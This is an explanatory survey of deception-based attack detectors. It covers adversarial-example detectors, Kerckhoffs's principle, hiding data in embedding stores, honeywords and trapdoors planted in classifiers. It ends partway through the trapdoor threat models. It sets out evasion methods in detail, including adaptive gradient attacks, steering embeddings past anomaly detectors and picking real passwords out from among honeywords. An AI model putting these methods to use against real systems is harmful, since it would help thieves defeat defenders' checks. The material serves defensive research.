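# Decoys, hidden checks and secret randomness in attack detectors, and how far they can be trusted once the attacker knows

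## Background: what a detector's attacker is assumed to know

An attack detector labels an input, a login or an action as an attack or as normal. Most detectors look for traces that attacks leave by themselves, such as an odd pattern of pixels or an unusual series of commands. A smaller group works by deceiving the attacker. In some of these, the defender plants a decoy, a false target that normal use does not touch, and treats contact with it as evidence of an attack. In others, the defender makes a random choice that the attacker cannot see and so cannot plan around. Examples of this group include password files with false passwords, networks with false machines, and image classifiers with weaknesses that their owners planted.

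Such detectors can fail when the attacker knows about them. An intruder who knows that a machine is a decoy, for example, can leave it alone. How much protection remains depends on what the defender was hiding, and designers of secret systems were arguing about this long before computers. Much of the recent evidence comes from machine learning, where researchers can test the same detector against an uninformed attacker, who does not know that the defence exists, and then against an informed one, who knows how it works.

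### Adversarial examples and detectors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The usual setting is image recognition, where a neural network uses an image's pixel values to compute a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) define the attacker's problem as finding an image x′ that is close to a natural image x but gets a different label. The attack is "targeted" if the attacker wants one particular wrong label t. Carlini and Wagner measure closeness by Euclidean distance, or L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel.

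The attacker finds x′ by gradient descent, the method that engineers also use to train networks. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per pixel, which gives the effect of a small change in that pixel on the network's output. In training, the engineer holds the images fixed and adjusts the network. The attacker holds the network fixed and adjusts the image, one small step at a time. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises

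‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term keeps the new image near the old one. The second is a loss that falls as the network comes to prefer the wrong class. Writing Z(x′)ᵢ for the network's raw score for class i, it is

ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The inner difference compares the target class with its highest-scoring rival, and once it drops below zero the network gives the attacker's label. The number κ sets how far below zero the search continues, and so how confident the network is in the wrong label. The constant c balances the two aims. If c is too small, the image keeps its correct label, and if c is too large, the image visibly differs from the original, so the attack searches for a value in between.

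All of this requires access to the network's internals. An attacker without that access can often rely on transfer, where an adversarial example made on one model also works against another. The attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it, and submits the result to the real system. This often works even when the two models have different architectures and training data.

Early attempts to make networks label adversarial examples correctly mostly failed, and by 2017 many researchers had turned to detection instead. A detector is a second procedure, used alongside the classifier, that rejects suspicious inputs. The attacker now has to cause a wrong label without triggering the detector. This need not be much harder for an attacker who knows the detector. Carlini and Wagner combined a classifier for N classes with its detector into one artificial network for N + 1 classes, which outputs the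 extra class whenever the detector raises an alarm. They then ran their ordinary attack on the combined network, aiming for one of the original N classes, so that any successful image would fool both the classifier and the detector.

Detectors usually give each input a score and flag everything above a threshold. Suppose four attacks score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four normal inputs score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 flags three of the four attacks (a detection rate of 75%) and one of the four normal inputs (a false positive rate of 25%). Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive but cuts the detection rate to 50%. The AUC ("area under the curve") summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the share of attack–normal pairs in which the attack has the higher score, here 13 of 16 pairs, or 0.81. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and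 random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tends to score attacks lower than normal inputs.

An accuracy figure alone can mislead, because 60% may come from a detector that never raises a false alarm or from one that flags nearly everything. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask for the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Even at that rate, a service that receives a million normal inputs a day would have 10,000 false alarms. Decoys are appealing partly because normal users have no reason to touch them, so they should raise few false alarms.

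### Kerckhoffs's principle

The classic rule about what a defender may hide comes from military ciphers. In January 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for a cipher that army commanders could rely on indefinitely. The second is that the system must not require secrecy. *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, by Gantmann and Akhawe, reprints an English version in which the system "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". The third is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will.

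Kerckhoffs had a practical reason for treating the system and the key so differently. He objected to secrecy in the material part of a system, meaning its tables, code dictionaries and machines. An army that wants many officers to use a cipher has to give them all these things, and the enemy may then capture them in any engagement involving one of those officers, so the secret can get out without a traitor. He wanted the War Ministry to accept only a method that it could teach openly in its military schools and that neighbouring countries could copy if they liked. A key is short, few people need it, and they can agree on another if it is lost.

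Kerckhoffs wrote that the ability to change keys was essential but also a deceptive advantage, and that it would be a mistake to count on it through the upheavals of a long campaign. Gantmann and Akhawe remark that readers of Kerckhoffs often forget the clause about replacing the key. That clause can be hard for a machine-learning defence to meet, because changing a secret that the defender has trained into a model may require retraining.

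Petitcolas's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives the modern definition, which is that the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that designers should consider everything else, including the algorithm, public knowledge. Designers should therefore work as if the enemy already had the design, though they need not publish it. Relying instead on the attacker's ignorance of the design is called security through obscurity.

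Claude Shannon's 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* put the rule in a form that allows calculation. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", including the probability with which the sender chooses each key. He gave two replies to the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system. First, the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and in the long run it is also realistic, because a designer has to expect the enemy to find the system out. Second, the same theory covers an enemy who does not know the system. If the enemy cannot tell which of three types of cipher the sender used, one can treat the choice of type as part of the key.

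That reply lets us compare secret designs and secret keys by counting the possibilities. A choice among three designs is a key with three possible values. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has 26! possible keys, a number with 27 digits. Shannon also pointed out that a system with only one possible key has no secrecy, since the enemy can decrypt messages by applying the inverse. A defence whose only secret is its design has almost no secrecy once somebody describes the design.

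A large number of possible keys doesn't guarantee security either. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of intercepted text are enough, in principle, to determine the key of a simple substitution cipher when the message is in ordinary English. Each message reveals a little about the key, and this information accumulates. An attacker who can send inputs to a detector and see its answers is in a similar position.

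Shannon excluded "concealment systems" from his theory of secrecy because he considered them mainly a psychological problem. These systems, such as invisible ink and messages hidden in innocent text, hide the existence of a message. Many decoys also pose a psychological problem, because they depend on what the attacker believes. A defender can't use Shannon's mathematics to work out how long such a belief will last, and has to find out by experiment.

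Computer security adopted Kerckhoffs's rule as "open design", a phrase that *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) traces to Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder in 1975. A protection mechanism should depend on attackers lacking particular keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than the design, rather than on their ignorance of how it works. Outsiders can then inspect the mechanism without weakening it. Keeping the workings of a widely distributed system secret is also unrealistic.

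Some people objected to the rule from the start, especially those used to military security. They agreed that a mechanism should hold up even if the enemy understood it, but they still wanted its design kept secret, because intruders who have to learn it by trial and error are more likely to get caught. By 1975, Hollingsworth had also proposed building in apparent programming errors and watching for anyone who tried to exploit them. The idea resembles the planted weaknesses that later appeared in machine learning.

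### What a defence can hide

Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning. They say a defender may keep a small amount of information secret but should justify doing so. They require the secret to be easy to replace, with an efficient procedure for generating a new one after a leak. It must also be nonextractable, meaning that an attacker who queries the system learns nothing about the secret from the answers.

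Carlini and colleagues' example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output of a network. Suppose the network would normally give three classes the scores 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the defended system returns 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. An attacker who knows the normal scores can subtract them from the returned ones and recover the vector, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, after a single query. The secret passes the first test because the defender can easily draw a new vector, but the attacker can recover that one with another query. Carlini and colleagues accept randomness that the system draws afresh for every input, provided they may assume the attacker knows its distribution.

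Between these two cases and the older practice of hiding the whole mechanism, a defence may hide four different things.

| Hidden from the attacker | Example | After a leak, the defender must | How the attacker may learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the defence exists | A decoy machine that looks like a real server | Find another defence, or hope that the news does not spread | A publication, a warning from somebody else, an odd response to a probe |
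| How it works | A commercial detector with unpublished rules | Redesign it | Reverse engineering, a leaked document, many queries |
| A fixed key | The pattern that sets off a trapdoor, a weakness planted in a model by its owner | Draw a new key, and retrain if the key is part of the model | Theft, or inference from the system's answers |
| A fresh random draw | A detector that alters each input at random before judging it | Do nothing, since the draw has already expired | Not in advance, though the attacker can prepare for the typical draw |

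One defence can hide several of these. A company might use a keyed detector, publish nothing about its design and not admit that the detector exists. Its first test results will then reflect both the strength of the key and the attacker's ignorance of everything else, and only an experiment that reveals the design to the attacker can separate the two. Fresh randomness passes both tests almost by construction, but it hides only which draw comes next, and an attacker whose input succeeds under most draws does not need to predict any of them.

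Experimenters therefore have to state what their attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner use three levels. Their "zero-knowledge" adversary attacks the plain classifier and does not know that a detector is in place. The "limited-knowledge" adversary knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. The "perfect-knowledge" adversary also has the detector's parameters.

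Researchers also classify attacks as white-box, grey-box or black-box, depending on whether the attacker sees all of the model, part of it, or only its answers. These terms describe access to a particular model, not what the attacker has read. An attacker with black-box access to a detector may still know its published design in detail, and Carlini and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume the algorithm is secret even in a black-box setting.

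### How adaptive attacks became the standard

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. Machine-learning researchers did not always insist on testing defences against such attacks. Carlini and Wagner changed that with a survey of ten detectors, taken from the first seven papers to propose detecting adversarial examples. They used two collections of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the colour photographs of ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10.

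One of the ten, by Grosse and colleagues, illustrates the pattern. It is a classifier retrained with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples made by attacking the original network without knowledge of the change, and it labelled half of the rest correctly. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack directly on the retrained network, and it succeeded every time. The defence only raised the average distance between the altered digit and the original from 2.05 to 2.26, about 10%. On CIFAR-10, for which its designers had claimed nothing, it detected 70% of attacks with a false positive rate of 40%, even when the attacker didn't know about the defence.

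A second detector blurred each image before classification by averaging every 3 × 3 block of pixels. This undid 80% of the attacks that only just fooled the network. But a block average has the same mathematical form as a network layer, so the informed attacker placed that layer in front of the classifier and attacked the longer network. The detector had no key, so knowing its design was enough to produce adversarial examples as close to the originals as before.

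Withholding the trained detector did not help much either. One detector compared each input with the density of the training data. An attacker built their own version of it using 5% of the data, none of which the defender had used, and the attack on that version also worked on the real detector with no extra distortion.

Six of the ten detectors did notably worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker knew nothing about them. All ten failed against informed attackers. Five added no robustness, three added only a little, and the other two helped only on the simple images. The detector that held up best injected randomness into the network, but most attempts to fool it still succeeded. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten because the code was not public, and a designer could object that a rebuilt detector is weaker than the original. But several of the designers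 discussed their methods with them, and the result was the same across very different methods.

By 2019 Carlini and colleagues were calling any evaluation without adaptive attacks "fundamentally flawed". One reason they gave was that researchers had tuned every existing attack to existing defences, so a new defence may stop those attacks by accident. This often happens through gradient masking, in which the defence makes the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples but doesn't remove them. The standard attack then fails and the defence looks strong, but an attacker who notices the masking can approximate the gradient from queries, choose another loss function, or transfer examples from a substitute model.

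They saw no justification for studying the uninformed attacker. Stopping one is "an absolute bare-minimum" and doesn't show whether a detector can withstand later attacks. The 2017 survey had included such an attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against a weak opponent. Its authors now regretted not making this explicit and discouraged others from citing the survey to justify the test. Attacks must also stay within the limits that a defence claims to cover. For example, if a defence claims to withstand changes up to an L2 distance of 1.5, only an attack within that distance counts as a break.

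Defences can still fail after their designers have tested them against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, although most of the designers had tried to evaluate their defences adaptively. The designers' own attacks were too weak or targeted the wrong part of the defence. A detection rate against an adaptive attack therefore depends on the quality of that attack, and a better attack may lower it.

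### The size of the gap in 2026

A small experiment in *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, May 2026) shows how much worse a detector can perform once its attacker learns about it. The paper studies embedding stores, databases in which companies keep passages of text as long lists of numbers so that a language model can look up related material. An insider who can write to such a store could hide stolen data by making small changes to the numbers, and an accomplice could read it out later. Security tools that scan documents do not check these numbers.

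Wanger trained two standard anomaly detectors on unaltered embeddings. A One-Class SVM learns the region of normal points, and an Isolation Forest scores points by how easily random cuts separate them from the others. He then altered 128-number embeddings, 200 in each part of the data, in two ways. The uninformed attacker added random noise. The informed attacker had the trained detector and used 30 steps to move each embedding toward values the detector scored as more normal, within the same limit on total change. The table gives each detector's AUC against noise and against the attack built for it.

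| Maximum change (L2) | SVM, random noise | SVM, informed attacker | Forest, random noise | Forest, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.580 | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.404 |
| 0.10 | 0.691 | 0.000 | 0.484 | 0.327 |
| 0.20 | 0.881 | 0.000 | 0.556 | 0.215 |
| 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.890 | 0.103 |

At the largest change, the SVM went from flawless to completely wrong, ranking every altered embedding as more normal than every clean one. The altered embeddings also stayed closer in direction to the originals than the noisy ones did (cosine similarity 0.999 against 0.894), so the changes would hardly affect ordinary searches. A second detector would not have helped, because the attack built for the SVM also drove the Isolation Forest to 0.000, lower than the attack built for the forest itself did.

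A defender who expected an attack to drive the AUC to zero could flag embeddings that look too normal. The attacker would then stop earlier, at an AUC near 0.5, where the score carries no information. That is all the attacker needed, so reaching zero shows how much further than necessary the attack could go.

The experiment comes from a single-author preprint, and the author offers a competing product. It tests evasion but does not show that the evading embeddings can also carry stolen data. The informed attacker had complete access to the detector, and Wanger did not measure an attacker who knows the design but can only send queries. He still considers such detectors useful as a first filter against casual attackers, for whom the random noise column may be the relevant one.

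A detector can also fail when its design has not leaked. When Wanger hid data by rotating embeddings through small angles, both detectors scored between 0.496 and 0.508 on four openly available embedding models, although the attacker had not studied either one. Rotation does not change the statistics they rely on, so keeping the detectors secret would not have helped the defender.

His own remedy follows Kerckhoffs closely. The system digitally signs each embedding with a public method and a private key, and any later change to the embedding invalidates the signature, however much the attacker knows about the method. The owner can replace the key after a leak. But Wanger acknowledges that anyone who holds the key, or can get an altered embedding signed as it enters the store, can defeat the scheme. The main attacker in his study is an engineer with write access to that part of the system.

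## Decoy passwords in a stolen password file

Most websites store a hash of each password instead of the password itself, and compare hashes when someone logs in. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A thief who copies the file can still hash likely passwords and look for matches. With a match, the thief can log in as the user, and the site has no sign that anything is wrong. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Analysis of Honeywords*, mention Dropbox, which lost 68 million passwords in 2012 and did not ask its users to change them until 2016, when the data appeared in public.

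*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposed storing false passwords, called honeywords, beside the true one, so that a thief who tries to log in with a false password reveals the theft. Administrators were already setting up fake accounts for this purpose, but a thief may be able to tell a fake username from a real one. Honeywords apply the same idea to every real account.

### How the alarm works

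When a user chooses a password, the site generates 19 honeywords, shuffles all 20 candidates and stores their hashes in that order. It sends the position of the true password, say 7, to a separate server called the honeychecker and keeps no copy of that number. The honeychecker stores one number per user and accepts only two commands, one to set a user's number and one to check a number against it.

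At login, the site hashes what the visitor typed and looks for the result in that user's list. If there is no match, the visitor typed an ordinary wrong password, and the site refuses the login. If the result matches the hash at position 12, the site sends that number to the honeychecker, which raises an alarm because the true password is at position 7. The user never saw the honeyword at position 12, so the visitor probably got it from the stolen file. The site can then lock the account, divert the visitor to a decoy system, or make all users choose new passwords.

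Juels and Rivest assume that the thief has the whole file and has reversed most of the hashes. The thief may also know how the scheme works and which program generated the honeywords. Only the position of the true password has to stay hidden, so the scheme itself can be public. A thief who wants to use a stolen password has to pick one of the 20 candidates. Knowing that 19 are false doesn't help with the choice, though it might deter the thief from trying.

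The scheme does not protect against an intruder who stays on the login server and records passwords as users type them. Juels and Rivest designed it so that if the honeychecker's numbers leak along with the password file, the honeywords stop working but the site is still as secure as it was before it introduced them.

### Flatness and the odds of getting caught

The thief should have no way to tell the true password from the honeywords. Juels and Rivest measure this with a game in which the attacker sees a user's list and makes one guess. A generation method is "ε-flat" if the best possible attacker guesses correctly with probability ε. Anyone can guess at random, so for a list of k passwords ε is at least 1/k, and a method that reaches 1/k is perfectly flat. With a perfectly flat method and a list of 20 passwords, the thief has a 5% chance of guessing correctly and a 95% chance of triggering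 the alarm.

Suppose instead that the thief guesses correctly 30% of the time. The chance of an alarm on one account falls from 95% to 70%. If the guesses are independent, the thief's chance of entering ten accounts without an alarm is 0.3¹⁰, or about 1 in 170,000, compared with 1 in 10 trillion for perfectly flat lists. Either way, the site almost certainly learns of the theft. Juels and Rivest likewise wrote that even a 25% chance of catching each guess could be enough to detect large-scale use of a stolen file.

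This calculation assumes that the site reacts to a single honeyword, which may be unwise if false alarms are common. It also assumes that every account is equally hard, but a thief with a million lists can start with the easiest.

### Telling the true password from the decoys

The simplest way to make honeywords is to replace the last few characters of the true password with random ones of the same type. This works if the user chose those characters at random. Juels and Rivest give a counterexample in which the candidates are "57\*flavors", "57\*flavrbn" and "57\*flavctz", and the real password is easy to spot because it ends in a word. Another method draws honeywords from a statistical model of the passwords people choose, and a hybrid combines the two.

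*PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on decoy credentials tailored to particular organisations, credits Juels and Rivest with a proof that a thief cannot identify the honeywords without triggering an alert. They claimed less than that. They wrote that these ways of generating honeywords offer no provable guarantee of flatness, particularly when the user's choice is recognisable. They also described the best attack. Let U(x) be the probability that a user chooses the password x, and G(x) the probability that the generator produces it as a honeyword. The thief should pick the candidate with the highest ratio

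R(x) = U(x) / G(x)

Wang and colleagues tested how well such attacks work. They collected ten leaked password lists containing 104 million passwords, split each list in half, and protected each account in one half with 19 honeywords. The simulated thief knew how the honeywords were generated and used the other half to estimate how popular each candidate password was. One list came from Dodonew, a Chinese e-commerce site, where 1.44% of users had chosen "123456". Replacing the last characters of other users' passwords produced "123456" as a honeyword for only 0.0057% of accounts. When "123456" appeared among an account's 20 candidates, it was therefore the true password more than 99% of the time.

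The table gives the results for the four generation methods that Juels and Rivest proposed for ordinary login pages. The last column is calculated from the highest rate in each row, assuming the thief picks accounts at random.

| What the thief uses | Correct first guess | Ten accounts without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (perfectly flat lists) | 5% | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Leaked passwords | 29–33% | 1 in 73,000 |
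| Statistical models trained on leaked passwords | 34–49% | 1 in 1,250 |
| The same, plus the user's name, birthday and similar data | 57–68% | 1 in 47 |

Training the thief on half of the same site's passwords favors the attacker, but Wang and colleagues justify it by noting that several sites have leaked their passwords more than once. The attack still worked with data from other sites, though less well. Against the Dodonew accounts, the basic attack on one method succeeded 38% of the time with Dodonew's own data, 26% with a list from a Chinese forum, and 20% with one from an English-language forum. The thief could also use the stolen file alone, checking which candidates appear in many users' lists, and this attack succeeded 33% of the time.

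Choosing the easiest accounts helped the thief far more than these averages suggest. Wang and colleagues let the thief trigger up to 10,000 alarms across Dodonew's 8.1 million test accounts. With perfectly flat lists, the thief would have entered about 526 accounts. Instead, the thief entered at least 710,930 against each of the four honeyword methods. The thief tried the easiest accounts first, and against one method entered about 110,000 while triggering roughly 100 alarms. At that rate, entering ten accounts carries about a 1% risk of an alarm. Honeywords drawn from two standard password models did better on average, but the thief still entered 58,122 accounts against one model and 150,459 against the other before the first alarm.

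A few passwords are extremely common and most are rare, so random changes to a common password nearly always produce a rarer one. Wang and colleagues concluded that no method based on random replacement can be flat. An equal mixture of three password models worked better, reducing the thief's success rate to 11% and the number of accounts entered to 1,113. They warned that a better attack might do more damage.

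### Passwords the thief already knows

In *How to Attack and Generate Honeywords*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2022) later considered a thief who also knows the order in which users registered, and they built generators that use the same information. Huang, Bauer and Reiter (2024), in *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy*, report that these generators kept the thief's success rate low under those assumptions. They then tested these and other generators against a thief who knows the user's passwords on other sites.

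A thief may realistically know a user's other passwords, since a 2020 report counted more than 15 billion stolen credentials in circulation. Huang and colleagues used a leaked collection that covered 196 million users after cleaning, about 48% of whom reused passwords. They took one password from each tested user as the password to protect and gave the thief the rest. A neural network they had trained to recognise passwords by the same person then compared the real password and its decoys with the known passwords and picked the closest match.

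With 19 honeywords per account, the thief entered at least 54% of accounts without an alarm, whichever generator the site used. The ideal figure is 5%. A generator based on GPT-3 let the thief into 58% of accounts. *Targeted Honeyword Generation with Language Models* (2022) also explores using a language model to write honeywords. With 99 honeywords per account, the lowest rate for any generator was still 47%. It was 48% with 19 honeywords when the thief had only one other password per user.

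Again, the thief could do better by choosing targets. For about 43% of accounts, the list contained a password that the thief had already seen elsewhere, usually because the user had reused it. On these accounts, the thief succeeded at least 93% of the time against the best generator and almost always against most of the others. At a 93% success rate, the thief would have about a 48% chance of entering ten such accounts without setting off an alarm.

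### Setting off false alarms

Honeywords can also raise false alarms. Someone who has not stolen the file may guess a honeyword and type it in, which falsely signals a breach. If the site responds by resetting every password, one malicious user can disrupt the service for everybody. Huang and colleagues add that after repeated false alarms, a site's operators may ignore the warnings or turn the system off. A thief who does have the file could exploit this by making the attack look like more false alarms.

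Honeywords are easy to guess when they closely resemble the true password. Suppose the site makes them by changing the last two digits. Someone who knows the true password, perhaps because it is their own, has 99 other endings to try, and 19 of them are honeywords, so a single guess triggers the alarm 19% of the time. With three digits the chance falls to about 2%, but 999 guesses cover every other ending.

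Huang and colleagues gave the false-alarm attacker the user's password, the generation method and 1,000 attempts. When a single honeyword could trigger an alarm, every generator produced a false alarm more than 27% of the time. The generator that best stopped the thief, with the 54% success rate, gave a false alarm about 89% of the time. The more closely honeywords resemble the true password, the harder they are for the thief to rule out and the easier they are for an outsider to guess. Requiring several honeywords before an alarm left some generators with almost no false alarms, but the thief then succeeded more than 81% of the time.

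These figures depend on the number of attempts. Many sites suspend an account after about five wrong passwords, which would make guessing much harder. But Huang and colleagues consider 1,000 attempts optimistic for the defender, and cite a recommendation that accounts withstand a million.

To reduce false alarms, Juels and Rivest suggested creating ten dissimilar passwords, including the true one, and ten variants of each. The site would ignore honeywords that are variants of the true password and raise the alarm for the other 90. An outsider who knows the password is unlikely to guess one of those 90, while a thief guessing at random still triggers the alarm 90% of the time. In *Bernoulli Honeywords*, Wang and Reiter (2022) instead select honeywords by a random process, which lets the site control the false alarm rate.

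Huang and colleagues see some promise in keeping false alarms very rare and accepting that a careful thief will get into some accounts, because a greedy thief would still trigger the alarm eventually. But in their tests, every generator set to avoid false alarms was ineffective on the 43% of accounts with a known password, so a thief could take all of those accounts and stop there.

No one has reported how real thieves respond to honeywords. The figures all come from simulated attacks on leaked password lists. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025), a position paper, describes the method as unused outside academia. Research on related decoys continues, and *Practically Secure Honey Password Vaults* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a new design for password managers that hide a user's stored passwords among decoys.

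### What has to stay secret

The site has to hide the position of each true password from a thief who has the file, and the honeywords themselves from everyone else. Hiding the method that generates the honeywords helps little. Huang and colleagues point out that a thief who knows only that the site uses one of several methods can try each one on a different account.

The positions are easy to replace, which is Carlini and colleagues' first requirement for a secret. If they leak while the password file is safe, the site can generate new honeywords and a new position when each user next logs in, without the user noticing. If the file has leaked too, users also need new passwords. Otherwise, a thief who later stole the new list could compare it with the old one and find the password that appears in both. Changing passwords is inconvenient, but a site whose password file has been stolen should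 require it anyway.

A later design, Amnesia, removes the need for a secret position. As Huang and colleagues describe it, a thief who has taken everything the site stores can log in with a honeyword without setting off an immediate alarm. The site detects the breach when the real user next logs in with a different password, because at least one of the two passwords must be a honeyword. Detection still depends on the thief choosing a honeyword instead of the real password, so the honeywords have to be just as convincing.

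Carlini and colleagues also require that an attacker cannot extract the secret through queries. Here a thief can test a candidate by logging in, but each wrong attempt may trigger the alarm. This protection fails if the thief can find out elsewhere which candidate is real. Juels and Rivest describe a thief who takes the 20 candidates from one site and tries them on another where the user has the same password. The second site treats the decoys as ordinary wrong passwords, and the first receives no warning. The experiments with personal data and reused passwords show that the thief often needs no login attempts, because users' habits reveal which candidate is real.

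Juels and Rivest's remedy lets the site choose part of the password. A user who proposes "RedEye2" might have to add "413", and the honeywords start the same way but have different random endings. The list is then perfectly flat whatever the user proposed, and another site will probably assign a different ending. The user has to remember the extra digits, and someone who knows the password can still guess honeywords and cause false alarms. Huang and colleagues left this method out of their tests because of its demands on users, so the poor results of those tests do not apply to it.

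They did test passwords generated at random by a password manager. If the site drew its honeywords from a fixed or randomly chosen generator, the thief recognised the true password by its style more than 94% of the time. If the site first identified the user's generator and used the same one, the thief's success rate was close to the ideal 5%, with almost no false alarms. Honeywords therefore work best for users with such passwords, but these users need them least because a thief can hardly ever recover a randomly generated password from a properly hashed file.

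## Trapdoors planted in an image classifier

Honeywords catch thieves because a thief has to pick one password from a list. Similarly, an attacker who wants to fool an image classifier has to pick one of an enormous number of small changes to an image. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) try to influence that choice by planting a weakness in the network, called a trapdoor, that is easier to find than the network's natural weaknesses. An attacker who uses gradient descent should then arrive at the trapdoor and produce an image that resembles it closely enough for a detector to flag.

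Unlike most earlier defences, trapdoors leave the attacker free to find adversarial examples. The defender only tries to control which ones the attacker finds.

### Planting the trapdoor

A trapdoor consists of a pattern and a mask. The pattern is a set of random pixel values, and the mask determines where the defender blends it into an image and how strongly. Each pixel value x becomes

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ

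where δ is the pattern's value at that point and m is the mask's value, between 0 and 1. In most of the experiments m was 0.1 inside the pattern and 0 everywhere else. A pixel of brightness 200 that meets a pattern value of 50 therefore changes to 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 50 = 185, which is hard to see.

To protect a single label, Shan and colleagues used a square of 6 × 6 pixels in the bottom right corner. To protect every label, they gave each one its own trapdoor, made of five 3 × 3 squares at random positions with random brightness. (The squares were larger for one dataset with bigger images.)

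The defender then trains the network on ordinary images with their correct labels, together with images that carry a trapdoor and have the label it protects. Attackers use the same method to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule by which a trigger pattern forces a chosen output. Writing F for the network, Δ for the trapdoor, y for an image's correct label and yₜ for the protected label, the training minimises

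ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · ℓ(yₜ, F(x + Δ))

Here ℓ is a loss that grows as the network's output moves away from the desired label. The first term keeps the network accurate on ordinary images. The second trains it to output yₜ whenever the trapdoor is present, and λ sets the balance between the two. A network with a trapdoor for every label is trained with one trapdoor term per label.

Suppose the protected label is "stop sign", and an attacker wants the network to mistake a speed limit sign for one. The attacker's program changes the image in whatever direction most reduces the loss for "stop sign". Because of how the network was trained, a small change toward the trapdoor greatly reduces that loss for every image, so the program is likely to move that way.

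In all four networks, adding a trapdoor to an image produced the protected label at least 97% of the time. Two of the networks took no longer to train, and the other two needed 30 passes through the data instead of 20. The main requirement was enough training images with the trapdoor. With fewer than about 3 for every 100 clean images, the traffic sign network did not learn the planted rule, and detection failed.

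### Recognising an attack by its activations

A network processes an image in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The detector uses the activations just before the final step, which converts them into class probabilities. Writing g(x) for this list, the trapdoor's signature is its average over many images that carry the trapdoor:

S = average of g(x + Δ)

When a new image arrives, the detector compares its activations with the signature by cosine similarity:

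cos(g(x), S) = g(x) · S / (‖g(x)‖ ‖S‖)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The detector flags the image if the similarity exceeds a threshold. If every label has a trapdoor, the detector uses the signature for the label the network gave.

In a network with only three activations, two images with the trapdoor might produce (1, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 1). The signature is their average, (1, 2, 2), which has length 3. The defender sets the threshold at 0.8.

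| Input | Activations | Similarity to the signature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal image | (4, 0, 3) | 10 / (5 × 3) = 0.67 | Accepted |
| Ordinary adversarial example | (2, 3, 6) | 20 / (7 × 3) = 0.95 | Flagged |
| Adversarial example built to avoid the signature | (6, 2, 3) | 16 / (7 × 3) = 0.76 | Accepted |

The defender chooses the threshold by measuring how similar known normal images are to images with the trapdoor. A threshold at the 95th percentile of those similarities gives a false positive rate of 5%.

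Trapdoors lack one of the usual advantages of decoys, which is that normal users never touch them. A visitor either types a honeyword or doesn't, but every image has some similarity to the signature, so the detector rejects some normal images. At the setting Shan and colleagues used most, it rejects one in 20.

### What the theorem proves

Shan and colleagues support the design with a theorem. Suppose that adding the trapdoor Δ to any image x that does not already have the protected label produces that label with probability at least 1 − μ. If the activations of an adversarial image A(x), made from x, have a cosine similarity close to 1 with those of x + Δ, then by the theorem A(x) also gets the protected label with probability at least 1 − μ.

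A second theorem covers the case where the attacker's images come from a different distribution than the defender's training images. If the two distributions differ by at most ρ in total variation distance (the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same event), the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − (μ + ρ). For example, if a trapdoor works 97% of the time (μ = 0.03) and ρ is 0.02, the attack succeeds with probability at least 95%.

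Under both theorems, an image that resembles the trapdoor will succeed as an attack. Detection requires the converse, that every successful attack resembles the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues acknowledge in a paragraph on limitations that they have not proved that attackers will always follow the trapdoor, but in their abstract they describe a proof that attack inputs will closely resemble trapdoors.

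The paper proves only one direction, and that proof relies on approximations. It treats two lists of activations with high cosine similarity as almost equal, but cosine similarity ignores magnitude. For example, (1, 2, 2) and (10, 20, 20) have a similarity of exactly 1, although the second is ten times as large. The evidence for the detector therefore comes from experiments.

### Results with standard attacks

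Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker has the trained network and all its parameters, but not the training data or the detector. They expect the defender to keep the detector secure, and say that if it leaks, the defender can reset both the detector and the trapdoor.

Three types of attacker differ in how much they know about the defense. The "static" adversary doesn't know about the trapdoors. The "skilled" adversary knows that the network has trapdoors and that the detector examines activations, but doesn't know what the trapdoors look like. The "oracle" adversary knows every detail of the trapdoors, including the signature, and could use the published method to rebuild all of the detector except its threshold.

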